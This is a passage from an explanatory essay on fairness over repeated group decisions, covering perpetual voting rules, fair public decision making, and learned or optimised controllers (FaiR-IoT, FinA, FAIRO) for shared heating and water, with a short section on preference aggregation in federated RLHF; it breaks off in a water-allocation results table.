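Martin Lackner's perpetual voting, introduced in 2020, uses approvals instead of distances. In each round, people approve one or more options, and the rule chooses one based on those approvals and the history of earlier rounds. *Perpetual Voting* (Lackner and Maly, 2021) focuses on weighted approval voting in which each person's weight depends on their past results. FAIRO and FinA, two controllers for simulated homes, also use people's histories, but they learn or optimise their adjustments instead of following a fixed voting formula.

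One of the simplest rules is Perpetual PAV, named after proportional approval voting. A person's weight is 1/(wins + 1), where a win is a round in which the group chose something they approved. If each person in the room of six approves only the value they voted for, and ties go to the five, the rule works like this:

| Round | Combined weight of the five | Karl's weight | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
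| 1 | 5 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1 | −3 |
| 3 | 1.67 | 1 | −3 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 1 | −3 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 1 | +3 |
| 7 | 0.83 | 0.5 | −3 |

Karl wins again in round 12 and every sixth round after that, so he decides one-sixth of the rounds, which matches his share of the group. By Shin's measure, the other five lose an average of 1 per round and Karl loses an average of 5, the same as under the mean. But the mean never gives anyone the value they voted for, whereas here the other five get theirs in five rounds out of six and Karl gets his in one.

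Karl's accumulated extra loss still grows by 10/3 per round on average, so Perpetual PAV is unfair by Shin's definition. That definition requires equal losses, so a lone dissenter counts for as much as the five others together. Proportionality instead gives each person an equal share of control, and people who agree can pool their shares.

Lackner proposed three tests for such rules:

- **Bounded dry spells.** There is a limit, depending only on the size of the group, on how many rounds in a row anybody can lose.
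- **Independence of uncontroversial decisions.** A round in which everybody agrees has no effect on the other rounds.
- **Simple proportionality.** If n people each approve one option and never change their minds, then over n rounds each option wins as many times as it has supporters.

| Rule | Bounded dry spells | Independence of uncontroversial decisions | Simple proportionality |
|---|---|---|---|
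| Approval voting without a memory | No | Yes | No |
| Perpetual PAV | No | No | Yes |
| Perpetual Reset | Yes | No | No |
| Exponential Rule | Yes | Yes | No |
| Perpetual Consensus | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Perpetual PAV's failures matter in practice. Suppose all six people agree for 60 rounds, perhaps because the weather is mild, and then split five to one as before. Everybody starts the dispute with a weight of 1/61, and the five win 245 rounds before their combined weight falls below Karl's. If the dispute had started at once, they would have won five.

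Perpetual Reset prevents this by adding 1 to a person's weight after each loss and setting it back to 1 after a win. Lackner and Maly cite Lackner's proof that in a group of n people, nobody can lose 2n − 2 rounds in a row, though 2n − 3 is possible. In a group of six, the longest possible losing streak is nine rounds. That is less than an hour for a thermostat that decides every six minutes and about two months for a weekly meeting.

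Perpetual Consensus passes all three tests, but its weights take more work to calculate and explain. Lackner and Maly therefore looked for simpler rules. They proved that a rule can pass at most one test if its weights depend only on how many rounds a person has won, or only on how many they have lost. Rules based only on losses are never proportional. If the new weight may depend on both the old weight and the latest result, a rule can combine bounded dry spells with independence of uncontroversial decisions, as the Exponential Rule does. That rule's formula contains factorials, and Lackner and Maly call it "far from intuitive". They left open whether any rule of this type can pass all three tests. A later version of their work, *Proportional Decisions in Perpetual Voting*, also focuses on rules that are easy to explain to voters.

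These rules rely on the approvals people report, so people may be able to gain by hiding their satisfaction. Suppose Karl really agrees with the others for the first five rounds of the worked example but pretends to want +3. He still gets −3 each time, keeps his full weight, and decides round 6. If he had told the truth, his weight would have been 1/6 and the other five would have outvoted him.

Absence causes a similar problem, since the standard model assumes that the same people vote in every round. If Karl stays away for 60 rounds while the others get what they want, and the rule treats his absences as rounds without a win, he returns with a weight of 1 against the others' combined 0.08 and wins the next 12 disputes. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) proposes software delegates to represent absent voters, which would again make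 the outcome depend on guesses about what people want. *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (2025) studies how often a rule must leave a voter dissatisfied over time, rather than only losing streaks.

### Settling many decisions together

Perpetual voting treats every decision as equally important, though a cold bedroom matters more the night before an exam than on a free evening. *Fair Public Decision Making* (Conitzer, Freeman and Shah, 2016) lets people assign a utility to every option in every decision, and adds up each person's utilities across decisions. The model assumes all the decisions are known in advance, as they might be for a school timetable or a week of heating.

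Among n people, a person's proportional share is 1/n of the total they would get by dictating every decision. No rule can always guarantee that much, because if two people want opposite things and there is only one decision, one of them may get nothing. Conitzer and colleagues therefore define weaker guarantees, and one of their examples can be adapted to a thermostat. Two residents decide the temperature for eight evenings. One is at home for all eight and the other for four, and each gets 1 point for every evening at home with their preferred temperature. Their proportional shares are 4 points and 2 points.

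- **Proportionality up to one decision.** Each person would reach their proportional share if the group changed at most one decision in their favour. Giving the first resident every evening fails this test, because one changed evening would bring the second resident only 1 point.
- **Round robin share.** This is what a person can secure by going last in a rotation where people choose which decision to settle on each turn, even if the others' choices are worth nothing to them. It is 4 points for the first resident and 2 for the second.
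- **Pessimistic proportional share.** This is what a person gets if they control their share of the decisions but those decisions turn out to be the ones they care about least. The second resident's is 0, because all four of their evenings might fall when they are out.

The difference between the last two guarantees is important for turn-taking in homes. In the theory, people choose to use their turn on the decision that matters most to them. A controller that rotates by the clock doesn't offer this choice, so it can guarantee only the pessimistic share.

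Even the better form of turn-taking can miss obvious improvements. Suppose two residents want opposite temperatures but would each find a setting in between two-thirds as good as their favourite. Over two evenings, taking turns gives each of them 1 point, while compromising on both evenings gives each 4/3. Conitzer and colleagues compare turn-taking with two rules that never miss an improvement of this kind:

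| Rule | Never leaves an outcome that is better for someone and worse for nobody | Round robin share | Proportional share up to one decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-taking | No | Yes | Yes |
| Put the worst-off first | Yes | Yes | At least half |
| Maximise the product of utilities | Yes | At least 1/n | Yes |

The worst-off rule is max-min applied to utilities. It achieves the results in the table only after rescaling each person's utilities so that their round robin share is 1. The product rule is proportional fairness applied to the whole series of decisions. When the paper appeared, it was not known whether any rule could fully meet all three conditions.

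The proof for the product rule shows how it protects someone who has lost out. Suppose Karl would remain below his proportional share even if any one decision changed in his favour. We can rescale utilities so that his proportional share is 1 and everyone else currently has 1. If there are n people, Karl could gain more than n − 1 over all the decisions, while the others together have n − 1. There must therefore be some decision where a change would gain Karl more than the others could lose. Karl would still be below 1 after that change, so it would raise the product, because it moves utility from people at 1 to someone with less. But the rule chose the outcome with the largest product, so Karl's situation can't arise.

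Both of these rules are hard to compute exactly when there are many decisions. For eight evenings with two possible temperatures, a computer needs to check only 256 schedules, so in a small household the bigger obstacle is knowing next week's preferences. *Fairness Concepts for Indivisible Items with Externalities* (2021) gives a faster form of turn-taking called Max-Min Round Robin. It guarantees a version of a fair share up to one decision. The method measures a person's stake in a decision by the gap between their best and worst outcomes, so it can account for decisions that people mainly want to prevent.

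These guarantees also assume that the group can settle each decision independently. *Proportionality for Constrained Public Decisions* (2024) studies yes-or-no decisions where some combinations of answers aren't allowed, which may make proportional outcomes impossible. Slow heating imposes constraints like this, since a house can't be at 62°F for one resident at seven o'clock and 77°F for another at eight.

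## Simulated homes with learned weights and with discomfort limits

Voting rules with a memory follow formulas written in advance. A controller can instead learn suitable weights by trial and error, using reinforcement learning. In this method, a program repeatedly observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called a reward. It gradually learns a policy, meaning a choice of action for each state, that collects as much reward as possible over time. The designer writes the reward formula instead of specifying the right actions, and the program learns to maximise whatever that formula measures.

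A simple version, Q-learning, keeps a table with an estimated value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. After receiving a reward r and arriving in a new state s′, it updates the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

α sets how quickly new results replace old estimates, and γ sets how much weight later rewards get. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, but occasionally tries one at random in case its estimate is too low.

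Heating researchers still use reinforcement learning. *From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention* (2026) compares three such controllers for personal comfort and finds that the choice of controller mattered much more than the choice of data used to predict a person's preferences.

### A mediator that learns weights

In *FaiR-IoT*, Salma Elmalaki, an engineer at the University of California, Irvine, used Q-learning to heat a simulated house with three residents. The COVID-19 pandemic ruled out tests with real people. One program per resident uses PMV to learn which set-point, from 70 to 80°F in two-degree steps, suits that person during each activity. A second program adjusts how often the first one acts and how long it waits before evaluating the result, because people and houses respond at different speeds.

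A third program, the mediator, assigns each resident a weight and sends the weighted average of their set-points to the thermostat. If the personal programs' set-points are 72, 75 and 78°F and the weights are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the thermostat is set to 75°F. Each weight is a multiple of 0.2, which leaves 21 combinations that add up to 1. The mediator can switch from any combination to any other. Its reward depends on whether the residents' combined comfort score improves. With α at 0.9, each new result almost replaces the old estimate, and with γ at 0.1, future rewards count for little.

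The comfort score combines the average size of a resident's PMV over five days with how much the PMV fluctuates. The published formula adds the two, so a higher score would mean more discomfort, but in the text a higher score is better. Elmalaki presumably reversed the scale in the program.

Elmalaki first ran the mediator without any fairness term. By iteration 3,000 it had settled on the weights (0, 0, 1), which give the third resident total control. Elmalaki also scored all 21 weight combinations and found that (0, 0, 1) had the highest combined score, so the mediator had learned correctly.

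The likely reason, according to Elmalaki, is that the third resident spends the most time at home. A simpler house shows how this works. Suppose two residents want 70°F and are at home for 6 hours a day, while the third wants 76°F and is at home for 16. Multiplying degrees of discomfort by hours at home gives these totals:

| Set-point | First two residents together | Third resident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
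| 70°F | 0 | 96 | 96 |
| 72°F (equal weights) | 24 | 64 | 88 |
| 76°F (third resident decides) | 72 | 0 | 72 |

The total is best when the system ignores two of the three people. This is the weighted median again, with hours at home as the weights, so the third resident's preference alone decides the action once they account for more than half the hours. Someone at home all day has a claim to more influence, but probably not to all of it. Elmalaki ran no experiment that tests this explanation, such as one in which all three residents are home for the same number of hours.

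### Rewarding equal weights

Elmalaki compares the takeover to the "Matthew effect", in which the rich get richer, and adds a fairness term to prevent it. The mediator keeps a running score for each resident h, based on the weights w they have received up to time t:

u_h = (1/t) Σ (j/t) w_h,j

The factor j/t makes recent weights count for more. The coefficient of variation of the three scores, cv, then measures how unequal they are. The new reward is

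r = (1 − ζ) W + ζ F

where W is the reward for improving comfort, F is the reward for lowering cv, and ζ sets the balance between them. Elmalaki set ζ to 0.5.

The mediator now switched among six combinations of weights instead of settling on one. Two gave total control to the second or the third resident, one gave the second resident a weight of 0.6, and three gave the first resident 0.6 or 0.8, so priority passed from one resident to another. Comfort stayed below its maximum, unsurprisingly, since one of the six, (0.8, 0.2, 0), was among the two worst combinations in the brute-force search. But the coefficient of variation fell by a factor of about 30.

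That figure measures how equal the weights are, not how equally comfortable the residents are. Plain averaging gives everyone a weight of ⅓ at every step, so its coefficient is always 0, the best possible, without any learning. The mediator could approach equality only by rotating the weights, because ⅓ is not a multiple of 0.2. But in the house where residents want 62, 67 and 77°F, equal weights leave them 6.7, 1.7 and 8.3 degrees from their preferred temperatures.

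Unequal weights can also produce equal comfort. If two residents want 67°F and the third wants 77°F, weights of ½, 0 and ½ give 72°F, which is 5 degrees from what each of them wants. The formula for u_h also doesn't include who is at home, so a resident could receive their fair share of the weight while at work.

The evidence on comfort is harder to use. Elmalaki reports that the full system improved the comfort score by 42% over a fixed set-point of 70°F and by 59% over a fixed 76°F. It kept all three residents' PMV between −1 and +1, a band twice as wide as the usual standard. But a fixed temperature is a weak baseline because it ignores everyone's activities. The gain might come entirely from the personal programs. Comparing the system with the plain mean of their set-points would have shown whether learning the weights added anything.

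Slow learning would be another obstacle in a real house. If each of the 3,000 iterations needed its own five days of comfort data, the mediator would take 41 years to settle. A simulator can run through those years quickly, and a controller could be installed with the weights learned there, but those weights would suit the simulated household and might not suit the real one.

### Five ways to limit discomfort

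Zhao and Elmalaki (2023), in *FinA*, instead calculate the set-point directly from people's discomfort. The name stands for "Fairness in Adverse Effects". Person n's current discomfort at set-point a is the distance from what they want:

v_n(a) = |a − d_n|

Their past discomfort, u_n, is based on the last 100 decisions, one every six minutes:

u_n = (1/100) Σ (j/100) v_n,j

where j runs from 0 for the oldest decision to 99 for the latest. Because the older decisions count for less, a constant discomfort of 8 degrees gives a u_n of about 4, not 8. The record covers roughly ten hours, so someone who was too hot all night has usually lost the credit for it by the following evening.

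Zhao and Elmalaki propose five formulations of fairness, each of which gives the controller a different quantity to minimise. The first looks only at the present. If v̄ is the group's average discomfort, the controller minimises

√(Σ (v_n − v̄)²) + λ v̄

The square root measures how unequal people's discomfort is. Zhao and Elmalaki add the second part, weighted by λ, because otherwise a controller might achieve equality by making everyone equally uncomfortable. If there is one set-point and it stays between the lowest and highest requests, a single decision can't make everyone worse off, because any change brings the temperature closer to what somebody wants. It can still make the best-off person less comfortable to reduce inequality.

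The second formulation adds past discomfort to current discomfort and makes the largest of these sums as small as possible:

minimise B, subject to v_n(a) < B − u_n for every n

B is a limit on discomfort that applies to everybody, and people who have already used up more of it must get a temperature closer to their wishes. Suppose the sleeper wants 62°F, the worker 67°F and the person relaxing 77°F, and their past discomforts are 4, 2 and 1. For set-points from 67 to 77°F, the sums are:

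- sleeper: 4 + (a − 62) = a − 58
- worker: 2 + (a − 67) = a − 65
- person relaxing: 1 + (77 − a) = 78 − a

The first and last are equal when a is 68, where both are 10 and the worker's is 3. Any other set-point would raise one of those two above 10, so the controller chooses 68°F. Without a history, it would choose 69.5°F, the midpoint between the extremes.

This rule therefore adjusts the midpoint by half the difference between the past discomforts of the two people at the extremes. The correction can't be large, because even someone who has been 15 degrees from their preferred temperature for the whole ten hours has a u_n of only 7.4, which moves the set-point by at most 3.7 degrees. Like the midpoint, the rule is vulnerable to people exaggerating their preferences. Shin's balancing rule also minimises the largest running total, but it measures each person's loss against the group average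 and counts all past losses in full.

The other three formulations combine these ideas. Descriptive names are easier to follow than numbers, and the table shows what each rule would do in the same example, with λ set to 1 and all the trade-off weights at 0.5, as in the preprint:

| Formulation | What the controller minimises | Set-point |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Current equality | Inequality of current discomfort, plus its average | 70.3°F |
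| 2. Largest sum | The largest sum of past and current discomfort | 68°F |
| 3. History-weighted | The current-equality quantity, plus current discomforts multiplied by past ones | 65.1°F |
| 4. Fairness index | Inequality among the sums of past and current discomfort | 70.1°F |
| 5. Combined | The fairness-index quantity, plus the largest sum | 68°F |

The history-weighted rule weights present discomfort by past discomfort. The sleeper has 4 of the 7 units of past discomfort, so this part of the formula alone would move the temperature all the way to 62°F.

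The sleeper has suffered most so far, yet the fairness-index rule chooses a temperature further from the sleeper's 62°F than the midpoint, which doesn't account for past discomfort. The warmer house makes the worker less comfortable, which brings the three discomfort sums closer together, at 12.1 for the sleeper, 5.1 for the worker and 7.9 for the person relaxing. Compared with 68°F, the person relaxing gains 2.1 degrees and the other two lose 2.1 each. Jain's index rises from 0.84 to 0.89 even though total discomfort has gone up and the worst-off person is worse off. Zhao and Elmalaki cap how far anybody's sum can be from the average, but a cap on relative differences still lets the rule raise the index by making the most comfortable person less comfortable.

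The combined rule gives the same answer as the largest-sum rule because its two parts are on very different scales. Near 68°F, one degree changes the largest sum by 1 but the inequality part by less than 0.1, so with equal weights the fairness index has hardly any influence.

### Twelve simulated days

Zhao and Elmalaki tested the rules on 3,000 decisions, or about 12 days, in a simulated house where three residents in separate rooms shared one temperature set-point. One resident followed a regular weekly routine, another was fairly irregular and the third was unpredictable. The preferred temperature for each activity was the same as in FAIRO, the tolerance was 2.5°F, and each satisfaction rate covered the last 100 decisions.

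The results for the five rules, the plain mean and turn-taking were:

| Rule | Overlap of discomfort | Inequality of past discomfort | Fairness index of satisfaction | Divergence of satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current equality | 22.4% | 0.026 | 0.994 | 0.086 |
| Largest sum | 86.5% | 0.004 | 0.994 | 0.010 |
| History-weighted | 37.6% | 0.038 | 0.870 | 0.639 |
| Fairness index | 19.2% | 0.027 | 0.929 | 0.659 |
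| Combined | 83.4% | 0.004 | 0.992 | 0.139 |
| Plain mean | 24.8% | 0.157 | 0.868 | 0.648 |
| Turn-taking | 68.4% | 0.160 | 0.984 | 0.723 |

The overlap measures how similar the three residents' distributions of discomfort were, so higher is better. The inequality column gives the coefficient of variation, so lower is better. The fairness index is Jain's, calculated with n − 1, and the last column gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

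Turn-taking scores 0.984 on the index, close to the best scores, but its divergence of 0.723 is the worst of all. The two results are compatible because the divergence doesn't measure how far apart the satisfaction rates are. Rates that stayed at 35%, 40% and 45% would give an index of 0.985 but the maximum divergence. Zhao and Elmalaki conclude from the high divergence that turn-taking shows "no fairness" in satisfaction, which is too strong given that it scores near the top of the scale on their own index.

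The current-equality rule's rank varies even more between measures. It ties for first place on the index and comes second on divergence, but only the fairness-index rule has a smaller overlap. A designer who had to pick one score before the experiment could have recommended or rejected this rule depending on the score. Only the largest-sum rule is first or joint first in every column, so the evidence that it treats these residents equally doesn't depend on one favourable measure.

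Turn-taking had the highest overall satisfaction, which these columns don't show, probably because it can satisfy two residents at once when they agree. For example, if two residents want 62°F and the third wants 77°F, turn-taking satisfies an average of 1.67 people per decision, while the largest-sum rule, starting without a history, chooses 69.5°F and satisfies nobody. However, turn-taking often left someone more than 10 degrees from what they wanted. Whether that is better than a permanent compromise depends on whether people mind occasional large discomfort more than constant moderate discomfort, which can't be determined from the simulation.

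The largest-sum rule's very low inequality also depends on residents' preferences changing. In the simulation, people's activities changed during the day, so different residents could have the middle preference at different times. In a household where the three always wanted 62, 67 and 77°F, the rule would hold the house at 69.5°F. The sleeper and the person relaxing would be 7.5 degrees off at every decision and the worker only 2.5, for a coefficient of 0.49 instead of 0.004.

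For the fairness-index rule, Zhao and Elmalaki report an average fairness index of 0.929 and an average coefficient of variation of 0.624 for satisfaction. The second number is probably a misprint, because with three people, an average coefficient that high can't occur with an average index above about 0.77. A coefficient of 0.264 would fit the reported index.

The calculation is fast. In Zhao and Elmalaki's 2024 conference version, 1,000 calls to the solver took between 6 and 10 seconds on a laptop chip, or up to about 10 milliseconds each. Unlike the learned weights, these rules work from the first day, provided the controller already has the right temperature for each activity.

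### The claimed improvement over FaiR-IoT

Zhao and Elmalaki report that their rules are 66.7% fairer than *FaiR-IoT* on average. They give a coefficient of variation above 0.6 for *FaiR-IoT* and around 0.20 for their own rules, and a drop from 0.6 to 0.2 is a 66.7% reduction. But by their description, the coefficient measures inequality of weights for *FaiR-IoT* and inequality of past discomfort for their own rules, so comparing the two doesn't show which system treats people more fairly.

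The simple rules illustrate the problem. On past discomfort, the mean scores 0.157 and turn-taking 0.160, so by the same arithmetic both are about 73% fairer than *FaiR-IoT* and would also beat the stated average for the five new rules.

The figures don't fit together either. The five coefficients in the results table range from 0.004 to 0.038 and average 0.02, not 0.20. The value of 0.6 for *FaiR-IoT* is also surprising. The highest possible coefficient for three people is 1.73, when one person has all the weight, so an improvement of 1.5 orders of magnitude should have brought it down to 0.055 or less. Differences in houses and schedules between the two studies might explain some of the gap, but 0.6 is more than ten times 0.055.

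A useful comparison would run both systems in the same house with the same residents and score everybody's discomfort and satisfaction under each. It still would not show what people think of the systems. Zhao and Elmalaki present their result as an improvement in the perception of fairness, but their three residents are simulated as schedules and heat sources, so the study did not measure anyone's perception.

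### Later work by the group

FAIRO, the group's other controller for shared spaces, learns how to adjust weights for heating, water and lessons. Elmalaki plans to model how people's attitudes to one another affect shared systems and to deploy decision algorithms in real-life applications, according to *CAREER*, the summary of a US National Science Foundation award for 2024 to 2028.

The same award supported two studies that address this problem in language models instead of thermostats. Both build on *PluralLLM* (2025), a method for predicting how different groups would answer survey questions without collecting their data in one place. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) trained a language model to match the opinions of many countries at once. Each country's predictor scores the model's answers,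 and the training process must combine those scores into a single reward.

They compared the average score, the lowest, the highest, and a history-based rule that gives more weight to countries the model has served badly so far. The choice of measure mattered here too. In one set of runs, they trained the model to reduce the Wasserstein distance, which is how much probability must move between answers to make two distributions match. Using only the highest score, which ignores every country but the best served, gave a fairness index of 0.99 on that measure, the same as the average and the history-based rule. On Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of mismatch, it scored 0.90 and the other two scored 0.94.

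*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) developed the history-based rule further. Each group g gets a weight proportional to exp((1 − h_g)/0.1), where h_g is a running average of the group's past scores. Two groups with past scores of 0.8 and 0.7 would get weights of 0.27 and 0.73, so a modest difference in past scores has a strong effect on the next step. Once the fairness index reaches 0.99, training goes back to the plain average.

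Across three small language models and two collections of surveys, the history-based rule raised the worst-served group's score by up to 28% compared with averaging. Its average score was also usually higher than that of the rule based only on the worst-served group. The main exception was the smallest model on a survey of American groups, where the worst-group rule averaged 0.823 and the history-based rule 0.780. All these scores measure agreement with *PluralLLM*'s predictions of what each group thinks, so errors in those predictions would affect both training and testing.

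## One learned rule simulated for heating, water and lessons

FAIRO changes people's weights according to how well it has served them so far, as the history-based rules for language models do. It learns by trial and error when to raise or lower a weight, rather than following a fixed formula. *FaiR-IoT* also learns weights, but its fairness term rewards equal weights, whereas FAIRO's rewards equal satisfaction. Zhao and colleagues tried the same FAIRO design in simulations of a house, a water supply and a classroom, each with three users.

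### Satisfaction records

A rule that evens out people's treatment needs a memory of past decisions. In *Remembering to Be Fair*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023) point out that the fairness of a decision often depends on earlier ones, and that people may need to assess fairness during the process as well as at the end.

The designer must also decide how much of the past the controller should count. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, show that if a controller adds up everything each person has ever received, the totals grow without limit, so a learning program keeps encountering situations unlike any it has trained on. If the controller multiplies the old total by a factor γ below 1 before adding the latest result, the total can never exceed u_max/(1 − γ), where u_max is the most that one decision can add. With γ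 at 0.9, this limit is ten times u_max. In their experiments, a program that discounted past results learned fair policies, while one that counted them in full failed as the period grew longer.

FAIRO also gives recent decisions more weight than older ones. For each person i, it keeps two numbers, u_i for decisions that left them unsatisfied and v_i for decisions that satisfied them. After every decision, the controller adds 0.01 to one of the two, then rescales both so that u_i² + v_i² = 1. The person's satisfaction value is v_i/(u_i + v_i). For example, someone at 60% has u_i = 0.555 and v_i = 0.832. One more satisfying decision raises the value to 60.3%, and one more unsatisfying decision lowers it to 59.6%.

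The rescaling halves a decision's influence after 70 to 98 further decisions, depending on how often the person is satisfied. At one decision every six minutes, this takes seven to ten hours, so a resident who was too hot all weekend has almost no credit left by Tuesday.

### Comparing the records

The controller compares records by their direction, using the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if two people have the same satisfaction value and 0 if one is always satisfied and the other never is. Person i's similarity to the rest of the group is

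L_i = (1/N) Σ cos(c_i, c_j), summed over everyone except i

where c_i is person i's record. This formula can't be quite right. With three people, the sum has two terms, so dividing by N = 3 caps the similarity at 2/3. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless give 1 as the ideal and report values near 0.999. Zhao and colleagues print the same formula in their 2024 conference version. The program almost certainly divides by N − 1. With that change, the satisfaction rates they report for turn-taking in the house give similarities of 0.997, 0.994 and 0.993, close to the reported 0.996, 0.993 and 0.992.

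Suppose three people have satisfaction values of 50%, 60% and 80%. Their similarities, dividing by 2, are 0.919, 0.961 and 0.900. The controller prioritizes the third person, who is the most unlike the others, even though they are already the most satisfied. With three people, the lowest similarity always belongs to either the most or the least satisfied person, whichever is further from the one in the middle.

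### One sub-policy per person

FAIRO has a separate sub-policy for each person, which runs only while that person's similarity is the lowest. Such a sub-policy is called an option, the reinforcement learning term for a policy with its own conditions for starting and stopping. Zhao and colleagues use options because improving one person's similarity at a time is easier to learn than making all the records equal at once.

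At each step the controller does the following:

1. It estimates everyone's desired action and works out the similarities from the records.
2. It runs the sub-policy of the person with the lowest similarity.
3. The sub-policy raises that person's weight by a fixed amount, lowers it by the same amount, or leaves it alone. The controller then rescales all the weights to add up to 1.
4. The controller applies the resulting global action, updates the records and gives the sub-policy a reward.

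Three residents prefer set-points of 62, 67 and 77°F, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the house is set to the weighted average of 66.5°F. If the third resident's sub-policy adds 0.05 to that resident's weight, the rescaled weights are 0.476, 0.286 and 0.238, and the house's set-point rises to 67°F.

Each sub-policy is a deep Q-network, which replaces the table of values in Q-learning with a neural network. Its inputs are the three similarities and a flag for whether its person is the most satisfied. They don't include what anyone wants at that moment, so the weights can't respond directly when somebody goes to bed or starts filling a bath, although the desired actions that the weights multiply do change.

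### What the reward favours

Person i's sub-policy receives the reward

R_i = ζ F_i + (1 − ζ) P_i

where F_i measures fairness, P_i measures performance and ζ sets the balance between them. The tests used 0.5. The fairness part is 2L_i − 1 plus a bonus of up to 1 for improving L_i since the last step. In the house, the performance part is 20% the person's satisfaction value and 80% a score for PMV, the comfort formula.

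Both versions print the bonus with its sign reversed, so it rewards a *fall* in similarity. This is presumably a misprint, since similarity rose during training. The bonus is also zero for any change of 0.001 or less. One decision turns a record by at most 0.6 degrees, which is too little to change a similarity by 0.001 once the records are close. The bonus therefore disappears at a similarity of about 0.999, which is where FAIRO's similarities settled.

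Apart from the bonus, the reward differs little between small and moderate gaps. FAIRO's average similarity in the house adds 0.010 more to the fairness part than turn-taking's does, while turn-taking's higher satisfaction adds 0.020 to the performance part. Comfort as measured by PMV therefore influences the reward much more than its place in the formula suggests.

The fairness part also does not depend on how two records become similar. If the most satisfied person is the outlier, their sub-policy can earn fairness reward by making them less satisfied, even if nobody else benefits. Only the performance part discourages this.

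### Heating

In the house, Zhao and colleagues compared FAIRO with the plain mean, turn-taking and two versions of a single network. Neither version had sub-policies, and both were rewarded for the average result across all three rooms. One received the three similarities as inputs, and the other also received the number of the room with the lowest similarity. The satisfaction rates below are averages over the last 3,000 of 15,000 steps, or 12.5 days.

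| Rule | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | Average divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAIRO | 64.2% | 64.9% | 64.1% | 0.013 |
| Turn-taking | 74.8% | 78.5% | 69.8% | 0.516 |
| Plain mean | 45.2% | 50.6% | 48.7% | 0.218 |
| Single network, four inputs | 62.9% | 62.8% | 59.8% | 0.035 |
| Single network, three inputs | 65.7% | 64.1% | 68.0% | 0.085 |

FAIRO brought the rooms' satisfaction rates within a percentage point of one another, and they were far higher than under the mean. Compared with turn-taking, FAIRO narrowed the gap between the best-off and worst-off rooms from 8.7 points to 0.8, but the residents were satisfied for about 2.5, 3.3 and 1.4 fewer hours a day. This is levelling down, because every room was worse off and the only gain was equality. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge in the preprint that satisfaction was lower than under turn-taking and explain that fairness was one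 of FAIRO's objectives.

The tolerance probably accounts for much of the loss. Turn-taking always gives at least one person exactly what they want, whereas a weighted average can satisfy nobody, and FAIRO's weights move in small steps. If two residents want 62 and 67°F and have equal weights, a third who wants 77°F needs a weight of at least 0.8 to bring the set-point within 2.5°F of their preference. With a weight of 0.5, the set-point is 70.75°F, which is more than 2.5°F from what any of them wants.

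The rates also suggest that these residents often agreed. The set-points for the four activities are 5°F apart, so another person's turn satisfies a resident only if both want the same temperature. The turn-taking rates imply that this happened at 55 to 68% of other people's turns. Turn-taking would do worse in a house with more conflict.

Turn-taking also gets full credit for six-minute turns that a real resident might not feel. PMV provides a partial check. If PMV in each room followed a bell curve with the published mean and spread, it would have been in the comfortable band this often:

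| Rule | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 60% | 68% | 62% |
| FAIRO | 58% | 59% | 54% |
| Turn-taking | 52% | 52% | 50% |

On this measure, FAIRO did better than turn-taking but worse than the plain mean in every room. PMV was also more evenly distributed under FAIRO than under the mean, with an average divergence of 0.073 bits against 0.096. On each measure of comfort, then, a rule that needs no learning did better than FAIRO for all three residents, though FAIRO treated them more alike.

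Even the size of that advantage depends on the score used. Turn-taking's divergence of 0.516 bits is 40 times FAIRO's, but the rates differ by less than nine points. The divergence is so high partly because each room's satisfaction value varied little under turn-taking, with standard deviations of 0.021 to 0.024, against 0.047 to 0.050 under FAIRO. The table labels these figures as variances, but the reported divergences make sense only if they are standard deviations. If turn-taking's values had varied as much as FAIRO's, the divergence between its best-off and worst-off rooms would have been about half as large, with no change in any room's average.

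### The case for equal records

Zhao and colleagues argue that fairness research has concentrated on equal treatment and single decisions, and neglected equal results over time. People's preferences change, so a policy that is fair today may discriminate against somebody next month. Comparing histories is meant to catch this. Turn-taking doesn't adapt to these changes, so a resident whose habits diverge from the others' would fall behind.

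In their related work on discomfort limits, Zhao and Elmalaki cite social psychology research that links a sense of equity with cooperative behaviour. They infer that residents who think a system is fair are more likely to accept its decisions, which helps the system work. They also cite loss aversion, the finding that a loss can weigh about twice as much as an equal gain.

Loss aversion does little to support FAIRO here. Turn-taking produces fewer unsatisfying decisions in each room, so it stays ahead even if each one counts double. Loss aversion could favour FAIRO only if the size of the misses matters, since turn-taking produces larger ones. But that would be a reason to limit large misses, not to equalise satisfaction rates.

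The argument about cooperation would justify some levelling down if residents noticed the gaps and resented them. But they would have to mind a two-hour daily gap between the luckiest and unluckiest rooms more than losing up to three hours each. The simulation can't show whether they would. In the conference version, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't fully consider how relations between people affect their satisfaction.

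Levelling down also occurs in software that classifies people, for instance as being at risk of cancer. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) describes how many fairness methods reduce the gap between groups by making the software less accurate for the group it serves better. Some of these losses are necessary to help the other group, but Mittelstadt and colleagues object to losses that help nobody. They attribute these to measuring fairness only as a gap, which gives designers no reason to prefer helping the worse-served group over harming the better-served one.

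Someone who values equality for its own sake might think FAIRO's outcome is better than turn-taking's in one respect, because it is more equal, but still worse overall, because everyone is less comfortable.

### Water

The three households in the water simulation have the same daily routines as the residents of the house, converted into demand for water. Each household has a tank for its reserve. The supply is always 1.5 times the largest of the three demands, which is usually too little to meet all three. A household counts as satisfied when its new supply and reserve together cover at least 80% of its demand.

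Zhao and colleagues added two rules to the comparison. The first divides the supply in proportion to demand. The second is a weighted form of turn-taking, in which one household gets its full demand and the rest of the supply is divided in proportion to demand.

| Rule | Household 1 | Household 2 | Household 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAIRO | 54.0% | 54.0% | 53.5% | 53.8% |
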